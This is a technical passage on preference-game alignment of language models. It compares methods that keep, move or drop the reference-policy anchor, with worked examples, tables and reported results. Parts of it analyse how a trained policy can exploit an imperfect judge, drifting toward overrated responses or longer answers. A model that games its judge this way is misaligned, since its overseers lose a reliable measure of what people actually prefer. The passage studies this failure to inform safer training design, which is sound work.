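They also compared sampling with fine-tuning, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Nash-MD with τ = 0.01 raised the win rate under the outside judge from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0%. The fine-tuned model's outright wins barely changed, from 13% to 14%, and most of its improvement came from turning losses into draws. That looks more like a policy that had moved too little than one that had learned to exploit its judge, so the gap is weak evidence that a tighter anchor helps. One pass through the training data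 may not have been enough.

### Varying the strength of the penalty

*Towards General Preference Alignment* varied the strength of the anchor for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each update starts from a mixture of the reference and the previous policy, and a lower weight on the reference means a weaker anchor. The table shows the average score from ImageReward, one of five automatic scorers:

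| Weight on the reference | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.78 |
| 1/9 | 0.81 |

An equal mixture also gave the best overall result across the five scorers. The same scorers had picked the winning and losing images during training, so the experiment measures performance under P̂ alone, not true quality. Under P̂, a weaker anchor should raise the score if training converges and cycles don't matter much. The drop at low anchor weights is therefore more likely a sign of unstable training than of the policy exploiting the judge. A developer who chooses τ by the best score under the training judge would be tuning for stability, and could still end up with a policy that exploits the judge.

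None of these experiments varies τ and scores each resulting policy with both the training judge and either people or a stronger judge. Munos and colleagues came close, since they trained with four values of τ and had two judges available, but they reported the comparison between judges only for τ = 0.008.

To be useful, this experiment would need to report each policy's KL divergence, because a short run with a weak penalty can stay as close to the reference as a long run with a strong one. It would also need an opponent better than the reference, since both judges gave most of the trained policies win rates above 96% against the supervised model. As in the earlier example of a judge that ranks the best responses backwards, the win rate judged by people may peak at some τ and decline as τ falls further. The τ at that peak would show how strong the penalty needs to be for that judge and reference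 policy.

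## What happens when the reference policy is updated or dropped?

Everything so far assumes a fixed reference policy. Several methods replace it with the latest policy after each round of training, so the penalty limits only how far the policy moves in one round. The policy then approaches an equilibrium of the game without the penalty, and it can move further from the original model with every round.

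### Why researchers move the reference

With a fixed reference, training stops at the anchored equilibrium, which some other policies can beat. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, argue that this equilibrium does not reflect true human preferences. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, want a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. They call this property robust alignment, and only an unanchored equilibrium has it.

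Both groups use the same device. They solve the penalized game, make its solution the new reference, and solve the game again without lowering τ. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues try this on a cycle in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. With their starting policy as the first reference and τ = 0.1, solving the equilibrium condition round by round gives:

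| | a | b | c | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 20% | 50% | 30% | 64% |
| After round 1 | 27.5% | 28.0% | 44.5% | 52.9% |
| After round 2 | 35.9% | 23.9% | 40.2% | 52.5% |
| After round 3 | 38.0% | 25.8% | 36.2% | 50.7% |
| Limit | 36.4% | 27.3% | 36.4% | 50% |

A fixed reference would hold the policy at round 1, where the best rival beats it 52.9% of the time under the judge, P̂. That is a modest loss, and if the judge is wrong, moving to its exact equilibrium doesn't bring the policy any closer to what people prefer.

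A much weaker penalty on the original reference would also end near the unanchored equilibrium, but more slowly. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove a convergence rate for mirror descent under which halving the distance to the anchored equilibrium takes about 70 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 6,900 at τ = 0.01. Ten rounds at 0.1 therefore take fewer steps than one at 0.01. EGPO is a practical alternative to moving the reference. Zhou and colleagues prove that it gets within ε of an unanchored equilibrium in roughly 1/ε steps, and they list no comparable rate for Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO).

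### Why the rounds converge

Write π_k for the policy after round k, with π₀ = π_ref. For any unanchored equilibrium π̄, the inequality used earlier for weak penalties gives, in each round,

KL(π_k‖π_{k−1}) + KL(π̄‖π_k) ≤ KL(π̄‖π_{k−1}).

No round takes the policy further from π̄. Adding the inequalities over all rounds shows that the KL divergences of the individual rounds sum to at most KL(π̄‖π_ref). If this bound is finite, the divergence per round must tend to zero.

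Both groups prove that the policy converges to an equilibrium of the game without the KL penalty. The proof for COMAL assumes that some equilibrium gives nonzero probability to every response the starting model can produce. This is unrealistic for text, because each response in an equilibrium must win exactly half the time against that equilibrium, and gibberish would win less often. Wang and colleagues require only that the first reference policy give every response a nonzero probability.

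Neither theorem says how many rounds are enough. For the *average* of the K policies, though, a rate follows from the formula for a rival's win rate. Summed over rounds, it shows that a rival π beats the average policy by at most

(τ/K) · KL(π‖π_ref)

above one half. One anchored equilibrium at strength τ/K has the same guarantee.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization in practice

Within each round, MPO uses mirror descent with a KL penalty of strength τ (α in the original) for moving away from the current reference. When both players do this with a small enough step size η, the bound on the distance to the round's anchored equilibrium is multiplied by 1/(1 + ητ) at each step. Since it is hard to tell when the policy has reached that equilibrium, Wang and colleagues replace the reference after a preset number of steps.

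To store only one extra model, their implementation also uses the reference as the opponent and freezes it for the whole round. A round that trains to completion then ends at

π_k(y) ∝ π_{k−1}(y) · exp(P̂(y ≻ π_{k−1})/τ).

This is a best response to the previous policy. The convergence theorem requires the equilibrium of each round, which would have π_k in the exponent. The difference matters when preferences are cyclic. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues found that mirror descent without a reference penalty, which has the same form as this best response, moved away from the equilibrium in their three-response game.

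The reported results are still good. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model for safety over three rounds and scored it with a cost model not used in training, where a lower cost means a safer model. The average cost on one dataset fell from 6.4 to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4. GPT-4o rated the final model's answer better than the supervised model's 80% of the time and worse 10% of the time. A run without self-play on the same number of prompts reached a cost of only −4.2. The gains in general ability were much smaller. Four rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

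### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, use the frozen-opponent update as the method itself. Keeping the old policy would score exactly 1/2, so the best response must do at least as well:

P̂(π_k ≻ π_{k−1}) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π_k‖π_{k−1}).

Each exact round therefore improves on the previous one under P̂. But in a cycle, every policy can beat its predecessor without overall progress. The theory covers only the average of all the policies, while in practice Rosset and colleagues pick the single policy that performs best on validation data.

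DNO-Prct, the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), samples five responses per prompt and adds one from GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo then scores all six, and training uses pairs with a clear difference in score. The loss is DPO's, with the latest policy as its reference. As with DPO in general, the loss has no finite optimum for a pair whose label always favors the same response, so the density-ratio caps for exact updates don't apply. Training makes only one pass over the new pairs, which limits how far the policy moves in each round.

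In the largest run, six rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 11% to 33%. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions graded from 1 to 10, rose from 6.88 to 7.42 by the second round but fell to 6.97 after the sixth. In a smaller three-round run, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six benchmarks rose slightly. Rosset and colleagues trust the win rate more than the MT-Bench score because the win rate is measured on ten times as many prompts. The math result is harder to dismiss, and an anchor to the original model should limit this kind of loss.

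### How far ten rounds can go

Taking the logarithm of the equilibrium condition in each round and adding the results gives

log(π_K(y)/π_ref(y)) = (K/τ) · P̂(y ≻ π_avg) + a constant,

where π_avg is the average of π₁ to π_K. The final policy is thus a best response to the average policy, anchored to the *original* reference with strength τ/K. The density ratio can therefore reach e^(K/τ), the cap for a single round at strength τ/K. With frozen opponents the average runs over π₀ to π_{K−1} instead, and the cap is the same.

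At τ = 0.1, one round can make a response at most e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely. If the reference is updated after each round, ten rounds can make it up to e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times more likely, the same limit as a single round at τ = 0.01. If the penalty is dropped entirely, only early stopping restrains the policy.

The KL divergence of each round gives little warning. Take the earlier class of overrated responses, which the reference produces once in a million attempts and the judge always prefers. Each round at τ = 0.1 adds 5 to its log-odds:

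| Round | Share of the policy's output | KL from previous policy (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.002 | 13.8 |

With a fixed reference, the share would stay at 0.015% however long training continued. Here the KL divergences of the five rounds add up to only 2.7 nats, but the policy ends 13.8 nats from where it began. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A developer who checked only the fifth round would see almost no movement, because by then the policy has nearly reached the judge's favorite.

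A moving reference can constrain the policy more than a fixed one, because the overall strength of the anchor depends on τ/K, the regularization weight divided by the number of rounds. MPO's safety runs used three rounds with a weight of 0.2. If that weight is read as τ, they allow a log density ratio of 15 nats, against 125 for a fixed reference at τ = 0.008. The real anchor may be weaker than the weight suggests, because the pseudocode credits the win rate to every token. Wang and colleagues found in an ablation that fixing the reference gave worse results, but the fixed run's anchor was three times as strong overall. A fairer comparison for three rounds at 0.2 would be a fixed reference at about 0.067.

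In COMAL's language-model experiment, the initial settings correspond to a τ of about 0.0007, so even the fixed reference was a very weak anchor. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 42 iterations and replaced the reference after the first 12. COMAL's best policy beat the best from INPO, which keeps its reference, in 51.3% of comparisons, and COMAL kept improving for longer. The researchers also cut the step size to a fifth when they changed the reference, so either change could explain these results.

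### Keeping the original anchor as well

A second anchor can move without the first one being given up. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the penalty τ for leaving the original reference and add a penalty τ/η for leaving the previous round's policy. Each round is then an ordinary anchored game whose reference is a geometric mixture of the two policies, with the larger strength

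λ = τ(1 + 1/η).

Once the policy stops changing, the second penalty is zero and the usual equilibrium condition remains. The method therefore converges to π_τ. With exact rounds,

KL(π_τ‖π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) · KL(π_τ‖π_ref),

and imperfect solutions add an error term that grows as τ shrinks.

The original cap on density ratios also still holds. Let S be the gap between the largest and smallest log density ratio relative to π_ref. Each round multiplies S by 1 − τ/λ, because the mixture pulls toward the reference, and the judge can add at most 1/λ. So if S is at most 1/τ before a round, it is at most 1/τ afterward. In the rare-class example, the overrated responses would never exceed 0.015%.

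The second anchor is meant to add stability. Tiapkin and colleagues first study plain self-play for policies with shared parameters, such as neural networks, and can prove convergence only if τ is large enough relative to how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. The extra penalty regularizes each round's game strongly enough to remove that condition. Their proof still assumes a well-behaved parameterization, which nobody has established for large language models.

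The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces separate rounds with a second anchor that trails the current policy as a moving average of its parameters. The experiments used a 2-billion-parameter judge to train a 4-billion-parameter model and a separate 27-billion-parameter judge to evaluate it. Nash Prox beat online IPO, which uses only the fixed reference, in 56% of comparisons, and online DPO in 53%. This is some evidence that a moving anchor helps training even when the original anchor stays in place.

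### Can fresh comparisons make up for the drift?

Defenders of a moving reference can reply that each round also brings new data. If people compare responses from the latest policy, developers can refit the judge to those comparisons instead of relying on one fitted only to responses from the original reference.

The reply is strong when each round is short. Let ε be the refitted judge's error on pairs from the previous policy. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the false gain over that policy is at most ε · e^(1/(2τ)), with no factor of K. At τ = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 8 percentage points per round. Ten such rounds can take the policy as far as one round at τ = 0.1, for which the same bound gives no useful limit. If each of the ten rounds instead uses τ = 0.1, the bound is uninformative in every round, even with fresh labels.

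In the rare-class example, suppose people compare 10,000 pairs after each round. After round 1, about three pairs would contain one overrated and one ordinary response. After round 2, about 420 would, enough to correct the judge just before the class dominates. If the judge then learned that people always prefer the ordinary response, the next round would reduce the class back to 0.015% of responses.

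New samples are much worse at revealing responses that the judge *underrates*. Suppose the original model gives a good kind of answer half the time and the judge wrongly ranks it below everything else. At τ = 0.1, that answer's share falls to 0.7% after one round, 0.005% after two and 0.00003% after three. By then, new comparisons almost never include it. A fixed reference would keep its share at 0.7%, so people could still find it.

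None of the moving-reference experiments above retrains the judge. Rosset and colleagues use GPT-4-Turbo throughout, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues use one 8-billion-parameter preference model, and Wang and colleagues use preference models they train once. The labels on new responses therefore add no new information about human preferences. A large general-purpose judge may stay accurate as the policy moves, since its training never depended on the reference, but any fixed bias it has can push the policy in the same direction every round.

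Length may be one such bias. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented DNO-Prct with GPT-4o as the fixed judge. Over three rounds, the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model grew from 1,375 characters to 2,424, 5,365 and then 7,506. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 7% to 18%, but its win rate against an older GPT-4 model leveled off after the second round. GPT-4o also judged the test, so the gains could partly reflect its preferences. Resetting the reference doesn't always cause this growth. When Tsai and colleagues first fine-tuned the same model on highly rated answers, its responses stayed near 2,000 characters. Each result comes from a single run.

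Rosset and colleagues warn that label errors carry over into later rounds, and that the only fix is to return to the round that introduced them. Developers who reset the reference therefore need to keep the old checkpoints.

### What developers do now

In scalar-reward RLHF, developers still usually measure KL from a fixed model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most often they use the instruction-tuned model, because they want to stay close to its style. Some use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning instead. Other forms of regularization often appear with one generation of models and disappear with the next.

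Methods for preference games are more divided:

| Treatment of the original reference | Methods | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it fixed | Nash-MD, INPO, online IPO | Stay where the judge is reliable and the model is known to be safe |
| Keep it and add a moving anchor | Nash Prox | Stabilize training without changing the equilibrium |
| Replace it each round | MPO, COMAL | Reach an unanchored equilibrium |
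| Penalize only the latest step | DNO, SPPO | Keep updates stable while seeking an unanchored equilibrium |

The moving-reference experiments described here used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they say little about what the largest developers do.

One argument for dropping the penalty is that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to stay close to the starting policy anyway. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which reinforcement learning on a new task favored solutions with a small KL divergence from the original policy. Total drift still matters, because in the same experiments the KL divergence between the *initial* and final policies, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the models forgot of older tasks.

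Developers who reset or drop the reference can still measure how far the trained model has diverged from the original. They need to keep a copy of the original and, after each round, compute the probabilities it gives to a sample of responses.
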